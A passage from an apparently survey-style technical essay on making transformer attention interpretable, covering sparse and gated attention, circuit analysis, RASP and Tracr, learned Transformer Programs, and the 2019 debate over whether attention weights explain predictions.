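They also report that, with a variant of sparsemax whose sparsity can be adjusted, importance spread over more words as attention became sparser. But the correlations they print between the sparsity setting and the spread are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. They define higher settings as sparser, so these figures, taken literally, mean that importance became more concentrated. Either the sign of the correlations or the conclusion must be wrong.

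They acknowledge that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance and cite a 2020 experiment by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did improve explanations. But their basic objection is that earlier layers have already mixed the words together, and this does not depend on the exact correlations.

Sharper attention can still look more convincing. In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) sharpen attention in image classifiers. They compute the usual softmax weights and a second set that favours the lowest logits, then subtract a multiple of the second set from the first and rescale the result. With a multiple of 1, logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and almost nothing for the last two. No weight is exactly zero, because the method raises any weight below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value.

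They then used a post-hoc method to map which parts of an image mattered, and compared the maps with outlines of the objects. The share of the maps' strongest parts that fell on the object was more than 25 percentage points higher than for an ordinary vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet was 79.0 per cent, compared with 78.9 for the ordinary transformer. Agreement with object outlines measures plausibility. The evidence that the classifier relied less on backgrounds is weaker. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 81.6 to 83.8 per cent.

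### A gate on every connection

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) make attention sparse in every layer of a language model. This answers part of Meister and colleagues' objection, because information can then move between positions only through the few connections that remain in each layer. They take a trained model and train it further with a technique from SPARTAN, a 2025 system by Anson Lei, Bernhard Schölkopf and Ingmar Posner that predicts how a set of objects will change.

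Each connection gets a gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The model draws it at random, with a probability that depends on the query and key:

probability that gate_ij is open = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

head output = [gates × softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)] V

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the model multiplies the gates and the softmax weights entry by entry. Unlike with an ordinary mask, it does not rescale the weights afterwards. In the earlier example, "good" gave "not" a weight of 0.61, and the value at "not" was −3. If only that gate is open, the head's output is 0.61 × (−3), or about −1.8. If every gate in the row is closed, the output is 0.

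Each softmax weight depends on all the logits in its row, whereas each gate depends only on its own dot product. With 64 entries per query, an attention logit of 0.5 corresponds to a dot product of 4, and the gate opens 98 per cent of the time. At a logit of −0.5, it opens 2 per cent of the time. Subtracting 1 from every logit in a row would close nearly all its gates but leave the softmax weights unchanged, so a model can learn to drop a whole row without changing how it ranks the positions.

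A closed gate blocks a position's value, but the position's key still counts toward the softmax total, so closed positions can still affect how strongly the head reads from open ones. Suppose a row has one open connection with a logit of 2 and 60 closed ones with logits of −0.75. The open connection has a weight of 0.21. If the closed logits fell to −1.25, that weight would rise to 0.30, even though no gate had changed.

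Draye and colleagues use Gumbel softmax, as some word selectors do, to pass gradients through the random draw. It adds random noise to the dot product and opens the gate if the sum is positive. To compute the gradient, it replaces this abrupt switch with a sigmoid of the same sum. For example, if the dot product is 1 and the noise is −0.4, the sum is 0.6, so the gate is fully open, but the gradient uses the sigmoid's slope at 0.6.

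Training has to reward closed gates. Penalising the sum of the softmax weights would do nothing, because each row always sums to one. Draye and colleagues instead penalise the expected number of open gates, which they get by adding up the probabilities:

expected connections = Σᵢⱼ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Dot products of 2, −1 and −4 give probabilities of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.02, or about 1.17 expected connections.

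The remaining choice is how strong the penalty should be. SRA used a fixed strength of 10 for its alignment loss. Draye and colleagues instead set a limit on how much worse the model may become at predicting the next token, and let training find the strength. The objective is

expected connections + λ × (prediction loss − target loss)

While the loss is above the target, λ rises and training gives more priority to improving predictions. Once the loss is below the target, λ falls and training gives more priority to closing gates. The number of connections therefore keeps shrinking until the loss reaches the target. When the larger model's loss jumped at around 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates decreased automatically and the model recovered. An additional loss term kept the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model.

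### How many connections remain

Applying the method on one GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so increasing the loss by 0.02 raises perplexity by about 2 per cent.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Tokens per training sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
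| Rise in perplexity at the target | 2% | 4% |
| Share of connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Connections per position, per head | 0.07 to 0.14 | 1.1 to 2.3 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target loss. The sparse models are therefore slightly worse than the originals, although Draye and colleagues describe the method as retaining the original loss. They also appear to compare the sparse models with the original models as published. Dense copies trained for the same number of extra steps might have improved, in which case sparsity would increase the loss by more than this comparison shows.

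The last row of the table is a range because the percentages could refer to the whole attention matrix or only to the half that the causal mask permits. For 64 tokens, the whole matrix has 4,096 entries and the permitted half has 2,080, so keeping 0.22 per cent leaves 9 or 4.6 connections across all 64 positions. Draye and colleagues say that GPT-2 keeps far fewer than one connection per query, which is consistent with both interpretations.

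OLMo's percentage is only twice as high as GPT-2's, but its sequences are eight times longer, so each of its heads keeps about 16 times as many connections per position. OLMo-7B also has 1,024 heads, compared with GPT-2's 144. Across all heads, GPT-2 keeps roughly 10 to 20 connections per position, which a person could reasonably check. OLMo-7B keeps roughly 1,200 to 2,300 per position, or at least half a million for a passage of 512 tokens. Nobody could read all of those, although they are less than half a per cent of the original number.

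The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on a range of standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with longer inputs, Draye and colleagues trained sparse and dense versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4 per cent of its connections and found hidden information about as well as the dense one, scoring 0.919 against 0.918 on one test and 0.922 against 0.925 on another. Finding a single hidden passage may need very few connections, so tasks that combine evidence from many places would be more demanding. At that length, 0.4 per cent also still leaves each head 16 to 33 connections per position.

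### Heads that read nothing

In the sparse GPT-2, an average head reads from no position at all at least about six times in seven. All the gates in its row are then closed, and it adds nothing to the residual stream. An ordinary head cannot do this because its attention weights must sum to one, and neither can a head that must choose exactly one position.

This may explain why so many ordinary heads are attention sinks. A head with nothing useful to read must still put its attention weight on some token, such as the first one. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stayed high throughout the later layers, but in the sparse version it dropped sharply after the third layer and was close to zero from the sixth layer on. The gates seem to have let these heads do nothing without attending to the first token.

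A reader can ignore a head at any position where its row is empty, whereas with a softmax row of many small weights, the reader would have to judge whether they matter. But if the model predicts nearly as well with 10 to 20 connections per position, other parts of the model may be doing what the missing connections did. You et al. concluded that feed-forward networks compensated for fixed attention in their translation models, and the same could have happened here, since the further training changed all of GPT-2's parameters. Each remaining connection could also carry more information than before, which the attention matrix would not show.

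### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues' main evidence for interpretability is the size of the model's circuits. A circuit is the set of heads, other components and connections that produce a given behaviour. In one task, the model should continue "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a number from 64 to 99. A corrupted prompt changes the first year to 1301, so lower numbers also become correct.

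They run the model on the original prompt but give one head the output it had on the corrupted prompt. The more this weakens the model's preference for correct answers, the higher that head ranks. They then keep only the highest-ranked heads, freeze the others at zero or an average value, and count how many heads they must keep to preserve 90 per cent of the preference. They repeat the procedure for individual attention edges.

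Across four combinations of model and task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. In a separate example, where GPT-2 had to repeat a string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. Those nine heads also had a cleaner pattern, with each token attending to a single earlier token at a fixed distance.

The circuits have fewer edges partly because a closed connection cannot belong to a circuit. Sparse training reduced the total number of edges at least 230-fold in GPT-2 and 110-fold in OLMo, so the circuits' edge counts fell by a smaller factor than those of the full models. The reduction in heads is more informative because the training objective does not include the number of heads.

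Ranking heads one at a time may also make the original circuits look larger than they are. If two heads supply the same information, replacing the output of either one has little effect because the other still supplies it, so both rank low. The search then has to include many less important heads before it reaches them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that methods which optimise the whole circuit at once usually find smaller ones. The original GPT-2 might therefore need fewer than 61 heads to copy the letters.

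Circuit size, even when counted accurately, measures how much a person has to read, not whether they will understand it. Barez and colleagues propose judging such explanations by their faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and interpretability to people. Circuit size is most directly relevant to interpretability, but it is only a rough guide. Nine attention heads that each do something obscure could be harder to understand than twenty that each copy the previous word.

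The clearest example of a readable circuit comes from a toy experiment in which Draye and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model solved the task with attention spread over all positions. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits being added, then in the next layer to the carried 1, if there was one. This is recognisably the method taught in school. Unlike a fixed attention pattern, it also adapts to each sum.

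### Why a head reads from a particular word

To find out why particular connections are open and what they carry, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. A transcoder approximates the feed-forward networks with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can often give a feature a meaning, such as "large size", by looking at the texts that activate it.

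They then built attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the final prediction. Attention has to carry any influence between features at different positions. They measured each head's share by calculating the influence with and without the paths through that head. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs to account for 90 per cent of the influence. Because closed gates contribute nothing in this calculation, building a graph took minutes instead of hours.

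One prompt was "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model should continue with "small". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the influence of the "large" features on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. The five heads all read from the word "large" and wrote to the last position.

Draye and colleagues also worked out why the five heads attend to "large". The heads' keys depended mainly on features for opposition and size, and their queries on features for words in brackets or quotation marks. This explains more than an attention matrix does by connecting the choice of position to features a person can name. The explanation is still approximate, because the transcoder reproduces the feed-forward networks imperfectly, with a score of 0.82 out of 1 for this prompt, and the calculation holds the attention weights fixed while tracing influence.

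### Which model the circuit explains

A small circuit in the sparse GPT-2 may not exist in the original. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions, only 40 to 50 per cent were the same. Individual connections overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads paired at random. They consider this acceptable because they wanted training to reorganise the computation into something simpler.

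A circuit found in the sparse model describes the system that makes the predictions only if the sparse model is the one in use. If a company keeps using the original model, the sparse model is an approximation that behaves similarly but may work differently, much like the simple models that LIME fits. Training keeps the sparse model's average loss and output probabilities close to those of the original but does not require the same internal steps.

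The low overlap also weakens the claim that most attention is unnecessary. Draye and colleagues say the sparse models suggest that much of a transformer's attention computation is redundant, and Barez and colleagues, who include Draye, suggest that many attention patterns may be "redundant noise". But Draye and colleagues also note that keeping only the strongest connections in a finished model immediately damages its performance, so the original model was using at least some of the connections that sparse training removes. A more cautious conclusion is that a transformer can learn to do the same job with far fewer connections.

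In their survey, Barez and colleagues credit sparse attention with making attention patterns interpretable, and list the need to fine-tune a trained language model as its main limitation. They summarise the published results without retesting them, and stress that methods of this kind make models easier to analyse, but not completely or immediately understandable. Draye and colleagues likewise warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. They constrain only the attention, and leave open whether training with sparsity from the start would produce simpler circuits.

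The survey describes an earlier experiment in which a limited constraint failed. Researchers changed the feed-forward networks so that a few neurons would dominate, hoping each would represent one concept. But the weaker neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later normalisation step amplified these mixtures. Sparse attention could have a similar weakness if each remaining connection carries a more complicated mixture.

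Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers constrain more of the network by setting most of its parameters to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, this produces small circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Draye and colleagues' test of keeping only the top-ranked heads shows only sufficiency. But weight-sparse models perform worse as they become sparser, need much more computation to train, and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

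## Restricting attention to rules that can be printed as code

Sparse attention leaves fewer connections to follow, but a reader still has to work out why a head makes each one. Li and colleagues avoided this by having a person find rules in BERT and then writing those rules into a model. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead learned the rules through training, then printed the whole trained model as Python code. They built on a programming language that describes what transformers compute and a compiler that turns programs in that language into model weights.

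### Select and aggregate

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Its two main operations, select and aggregate, correspond to the two halves of an attention head. Select applies a predicate to the key and query for every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries. Aggregate takes that table and a list of values, and for each row it averages the values at the true entries.

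Suppose the keys are 0, 1 and 2, the queries are 1, 2 and 3, and the predicate is "the key is less than the query". Select returns this table:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | true | false | false |
| Query 2 | true | true | false |
| Query 3 | true | true | true |

If the values are 10, 20 and 30, aggregate returns 10, 15 and 20. The second row of the corresponding attention matrix has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An ordinary head can approximate these weights by giving the selected positions equal logits and the others very low ones.

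RASP also has operations that work on each position separately, such as subtracting one number from another. These correspond to the feed-forward networks. A program that reverses a word needs both kinds:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The string "hey" has length 3 and positions 0, 1 and 2. To reverse it, the program makes position 0 attend to position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and copy "y". The same rule at the other positions completes the output, "yeh". The program must first compute the length. One head can do this by attending evenly to all positions and averaging a list that has a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere. The average is 1/3, which a feed-forward network can invert to get 3. A second head then uses the length to select positions, so reversal takes two layers with one head each.

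A program that performs a task correctly may not describe how a trained network performs it. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the sizes their programs required. Two-layer models reversed their inputs with an average accuracy of 99.9 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for one-layer models. In a trained two-layer model, the second head followed the program's rule, but the first favoured the last position instead of attending evenly as the program does. Sorting departed further from its program, which needs two layers. One-layer transformers sorted with 99.0 per cent accuracy, apparently by counting how often each letter of a small alphabet occurred.

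### From a program to weights

Building the network from the program removes this doubt. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this without training. One of the programs it compiles computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler lists the program's operations, works out which values each one can produce, and translates each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward network. It then arranges them in layers, gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, and writes out the weights.

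For the input "xacx", the compiled feed-forward network marks each "x" with 1, giving 1, 0, 0 and 1. The attention head averages the marks up to each position and gets 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 entries per position, of which twelve hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the fractions.

Trained networks do not usually keep their variables so separate. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed the residual stream of some compiled models, training the compression to preserve the final output and the output of every layer. A compressed sorting model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. It had begun to store each token's destination as a single number instead of giving every possible destination its own entry. Measuring accuracy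 alone would not have revealed that the original program no longer described the model exactly.

The programmer also has to know the algorithm before writing the program. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way, and offer Tracr mainly for testing interpretability tools on models whose workings are known. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) also compiles programs written by hand, though in another language, into a transformer that fills in symbolic templates.

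### Learning the rules from data

Friedman and colleagues restricted the transformer itself, so that the network they obtain at the end of training always corresponds to a program.

In a Transformer Program, the residual-stream vector at each position consists of separate named variables, such as the token and its position. A variable with k possible values takes up k entries, with a 1 for its current value and 0 for the rest. Each head writes its output as a new variable at the end of the vector, so the output never mixes with the existing variables.

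Every head chooses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It also learns a predicate matrix W, which has a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Each row contains a single 1. The score for positions i and j is

score_ij = qᵢᵀ W kⱼ

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query variable at i and the key variable at j. The score is 1 if W pairs their values and 0 otherwise. If the row for "a" has its 1 in the column for "b", a position whose query is "a" looks for a position whose key is "b".

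The head puts all its weight on the nearest match, or on a marker at the start of the input if there is no match. Attending to one position keeps the output readable, since the average of two letters would not be a letter.

To train these choices, the researchers used Gumbel softmax, as Draye and colleagues did for their gates. Each choice is a noisy mixture during training:

weight of option a = exp((φₐ + gₐ) / τ) / Σ_b exp((φ_b + g_b) / τ)

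Here φ is an option's learned score, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature that falls from 3 to 0.01 during training. Suppose two options have scores of 1.0 and 0.4 after the noise is added. At a temperature of 3, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the head uses a blend of both. At 0.01, the first option has almost all the weight. After training, the researchers keep the highest-scoring option for each choice and convert the result to Python.

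Other parts of the model are restricted too. Some heads count matching positions instead of copying a value. A feed-forward network reads two variables and writes one, so the conversion can run it on every pair of values and print the results as a lookup table. The final classifier keeps ordinary numerical weights, which it adds up to score each possible answer.

### A program with two heads

In the simplest experiment, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter has appeared before, the model should output the number that followed it. Otherwise, it should output a token meaning "unknown". For "a1b2a", the answer is 1. The model has two layers with one head each, and a causal mask.

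Its first head learned to use positions as both query and key, and tokens as the value. The code has a line for each position, such as this one for position 5:

`if q_position in {5}: return k_position == 4`

The attention matrix for "a1b2a" is below, with the start marker at position 0. The last column gives the token the head copies.

| Position | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | a | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
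| 1: a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | start |
| 2: 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 3: b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 5: a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each number now has a second variable containing the letter before it. The second head uses the current token as its query and this new variable as its key:

`if token in {"a"}: return attn_1_output == "a"`

The final "a" therefore looks for a position where the first head copied an "a". It finds position 2 and copies the token there, which is 1:

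| Position | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | a | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | start |
| 2: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | start |
| 3: b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | start |
| 4: 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | start |
| 5: a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first "a" and the "b" have no match, so they attend to the start marker, which the classifier can treat as "unknown". The model got every test example right.

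The printed code also has position 9 reading from the start marker instead of from position 8, an oddity that its accuracy would not reveal. This does no harm because position 9 is the last position and the second head reads only from earlier positions.

### Where the accuracy gap opens

Friedman and colleagues then tried seven tasks from the RASP work. In the histogram task, the model counts how often each token occurs in the input, and in the double histogram task, it counts how many distinct tokens occur as often as each token. Frequency ranking requires listing the distinct tokens from most to least common. For the two bracket tasks, the model decides at each position whether the brackets so far are balanced, unfinished or invalid. Inputs had up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and up to 8 for the rest.

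Two later papers used the same tasks. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed the heads and the training method. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) trained 2,160 models of the original kind and also counted how often the complete answer was right. The table gives percentages for the best models, calculated over individual output tokens in every column except the last.

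| Task | Original (2023) | Adaptive version (2025) | Original, retrained (2026) | Complete answers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.79 | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 99.86 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| One type of bracket | 99.30 | 99.93 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Two types of bracket | 99.09 | 98.14 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 91.81 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
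| Frequency ranking | 75.69 | 80.80 | 82.89 | 16.45 |

Frequency ranking scores much better on individual tokens than on complete answers. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in addition of one- and two-digit numbers, where 75.12 per cent of output tokens were correct but only 2.73 per cent of complete answers were.

Lai-Dang and colleagues report a rise from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent on the double histogram task. The lower figure comes from their rerun of the original method, which scored over 98 per cent in the other two papers. In the 2026 experiments, complete-answer accuracy on this task ranged from 32.0 to 97.5 per cent depending on the random seed, so an unlucky baseline may explain much of the gain.

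Standard transformers, with numbers of layers and heads chosen from the same range, did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks. The exceptions involved histograms, probably because Transformer Programs have heads built for counting. The gap widened on larger problems. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, both kinds of model generally got worse, but in the hardest setting the Transformer Programs ended more than 50 percentage points behind.

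On ordinary text, there was little or no gap between the two kinds of model. They labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, and performed four classification tasks on short texts. Both kinds started from pretrained word vectors and had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The figures are F1 for the names task and accuracy for the others. The baseline gives each word its most common label in the names task and ignores word order in the others.

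| Model | Names | Question type | Film reviews | Subjectivity | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Standard transformer | 70.5 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Transformer Program | 76.1 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |

Film reviews and subjectivity are weak tests of attention, since a model that ignores word order does as well on them as either transformer. Question type is a better test, because the standard transformer beats that baseline by almost 14 points. The Transformer Program is 3 points behind the standard transformer there. Its lead over the standard transformer on names is more encouraging, but the standard transformer was small, with at most three layers, and had only about 14,000 training sentences. The result therefore does not show that Transformer Programs could match a large pretrained model.

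### The code is the whole model

An attention matrix shows only which positions a head reads from. In a Transformer Program, the code and the classifier's weights also specify what information each head moves and what the feed-forward networks do with it. Because the variables stay separate, no unconstrained head beside a constrained one can carry the same information undetected. The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues fitted to existing heads only approximate those heads, whereas a Transformer Program's code gives the same output as the discrete network on every input.

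A person can therefore pause the program at any line, inspect a variable, and know that the network contains the same value. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation is faithful by construction. Having the code also permits tests that go beyond a sample of inputs. Lee and colleagues examined a histogram program that had scored 100 per cent on its test set and found that it failed when the input was seven copies of 4. The code counted the seven copies correctly, but no training example had 7 as its answer, so the classifier had no label for it and the program returned 6.

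They then ran a second histogram model on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven tokens and found 42 errors, each involving a token that occurred six or seven times. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every input correctly, which nobody could establish by looking at attention matrices for a few examples.

Checking time grows quickly with input length, though. For the double histogram, an automated solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven, and had not finished length eight after eight hours. The researchers could still run the program on every input of length eight, but that also becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

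### Exact code can still be hard to understand

The best reversal program from 2023 was 713 lines long, even after automatic shortening, although a person can express the main idea in two lines. The sorting programs relied partly on rules of thumb. One head attended to a 1 from positions near the start and to a 4 from later positions. Finding a 1 made the model more likely to place a 1 near the start of the answer. This rule is easy to read and makes sense, but it is not a sorting algorithm, and a reader would have to combine many such rules to explain the model's success.

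The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied each had 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. At the second position, a head correctly counted four 4s. Before the classifier used that count, answer 3 scored 15.9 and answer 4 scored 15.8. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4.

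This is an exact account of the mistake, and an attention matrix alone could not have provided it. But it doesn't explain why the classifier learned such weights or how the program ranks tokens in general. Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithm.

Text adds another difficulty, because the model learns its own word categories. In the names task, each word has four variables, and each variable has 32 possible values, which act as categories. One head copies the fourth variable from the previous word and makes the label "location" more likely if its value is 3. The words with that value include "at" and "In", which make sense before a place name, but also "Saturday" and "match". Another category groups Toronto, Baltimore and Boston with the surname Akram, so calling it "cities" would be wrong for some of its words. The code shows exactly which category a head uses, but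 a person still has to decide what the category means.

### Why training misses good programs

Even in the small example, the second head has 27 ways to choose a query, key and value, and 10 billion possible predicate matrices. Friedman and colleagues think the difficulty of searching so many possible programs limits their method more than the language does, because people can write correct programs for many of the tasks where training fails.

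They tested this on reversal with inputs of up to 16 tokens. A known solution uses the first head to find the length, a lookup table to calculate the opposite position, and the second head to read from it. They set some parts of a model to this solution at the start, left the rest random, and trained the model three times:

| Part left random at the start | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| All parts | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
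| Contents of the lookup table only | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Also the variables that the table reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Also the first head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Also the first head's variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Also the second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Also the second head's variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

The final classifier started out random in every case. Training could usually fill in the lookup table but rarely corrected attention heads that started out random. Friedman and colleagues conclude that a single random component in either attention layer is enough to prevent success. This is slightly too strong, since one run with a random predicate in the first head reached 99.1 per cent, but the other results support it.

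A model may also find a good solution while its choices are still mixtures, then lose it when each mixture is replaced by a single choice. In one addition experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model partway through training gave complete correct answers 90.50 per cent of the time, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16 per cent of the answer digits right. Later layers had presumably come to depend on blends of variables that no single choice could reproduce. The program extracted at the end of training scored 56.12 per cent.

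The guarantee therefore applies only to the discrete model, not to the more accurate mixture it came from.

### Successors and rules from ordinary models

Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to improve the search by gradually replacing softmax with sparsemax during training and by letting heads blend a learned rule with a continuous score. Their programs were somewhat shorter. The one for frequency ranking had 894 lines, compared with 1,334 in their rerun of the original. However, a blended head is harder to summarise than one that looks for a single value. Friedman and colleagues had considered score-based heads but left them out because each query would need a ranking of all possible keys. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented Lai-Dang and colleagues' 2025 changes, the result scored below their comparison models.

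Changing the training data helped more. With more suitable examples, and in some cases larger models and longer training, Lee and colleagues raised complete-answer accuracy to 76.30 per cent on addition and 57.60 per cent on frequency ranking. The selected models still made errors on six of the nine tasks. They had up to six layers and 24 heads per layer, but the inputs were still lists of at most 16 tokens or sums of two-digit numbers. The adaptive version's text experiments kept the 2023 input limits of 32 words for recognising names and 64 for classification.

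*Weights to Code* (2026) proposes another transformer designed to be converted into programs, which can also handle continuous variables. It reports performance comparable to that of methods based on recurrent networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead extracts programs from transformers after ordinary training. It finds that models that can handle inputs longer than those in training often contain simple RASP programs. Each model had learned a single synthetic task, and it is not yet known whether language models contain such programs.

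Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) later looked for rules in the ordinary attention heads of a real language model, GPT-2 small, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into features of which only a few are active at once, and then described what activates a head's output features. For example, under one kind of rule, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might promote "English", while under another kind, "Montreal" in the same place might suppress it. Around 100 rules of the first kind described most features well.

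This method leaves GPT-2 and its accuracy unchanged, but the rules are approximate, post-hoc explanations. They fit less well in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it only checked whether the rules could separate a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 cases where the feature was inactive, and did not cover weak activations. The code for a Transformer Program describes it exactly, but nobody has yet trained one to do what GPT-2 does.

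## Testing whether a constrained pattern is the reason for the prediction

The code of a Transformer Program fully describes the model because the constraint covers every component. Methods that constrain less of the model need separate evidence that it relies on its readable pattern. Researchers have argued since 2019 about what counts as such evidence, at first for unconstrained attention weights.

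### The dispute over ordinary attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main models were bi-LSTMs with one attention layer on top.

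One test ranked each text's words by attention weight and by how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in the word, then compared the two rankings. Average agreement on the classification tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was higher, at 0.65 to 0.81, in simpler models, whose attention layer read each word's vector before it was mixed with other words. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the layers below the attention, as Meister and colleagues later argued about sparse attention.

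Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of each trained model. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, and a typical shuffle changed it by only 0.006. They found alternatives like this in every dataset, with the main exception of the hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the label.

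Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no model had produced these alternative weights. The search ran separately for each text and could change every weight freely. Film reviews in one dataset average 179 tokens, so for a typical review the search could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

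They therefore trained a second bi-LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × KL(new attention ‖ original attention)

KL divergence measures how far one set of attention weights is from another, and the minus sign means that a greater distance lowers the loss. This adversary has much less freedom than the search because its single set of parameters has to work for every text.

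Another test used attention weights from different models to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores for one setting of λ. The distance between the two models' attention is 0 if the weights are identical and at most 0.69.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bi-LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
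| Bi-LSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial bi-LSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Distance of its attention from the original | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple network, ordinary model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

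The ordinary model's weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides, which Wiegreffe and Pinter take as evidence that those weights are not an equally good alternative.

But the same results also support Jain and Wallace. On long film reviews, the adversary classified as well as the original model, yet the simple network did worse with the adversary's attention weights than with uniform ones because they emphasized unhelpful words. The adversary's bi-LSTM had presumably moved useful information to the positions that received attention. A trained model can thus produce attention weights that mislead a reader about which words it uses.

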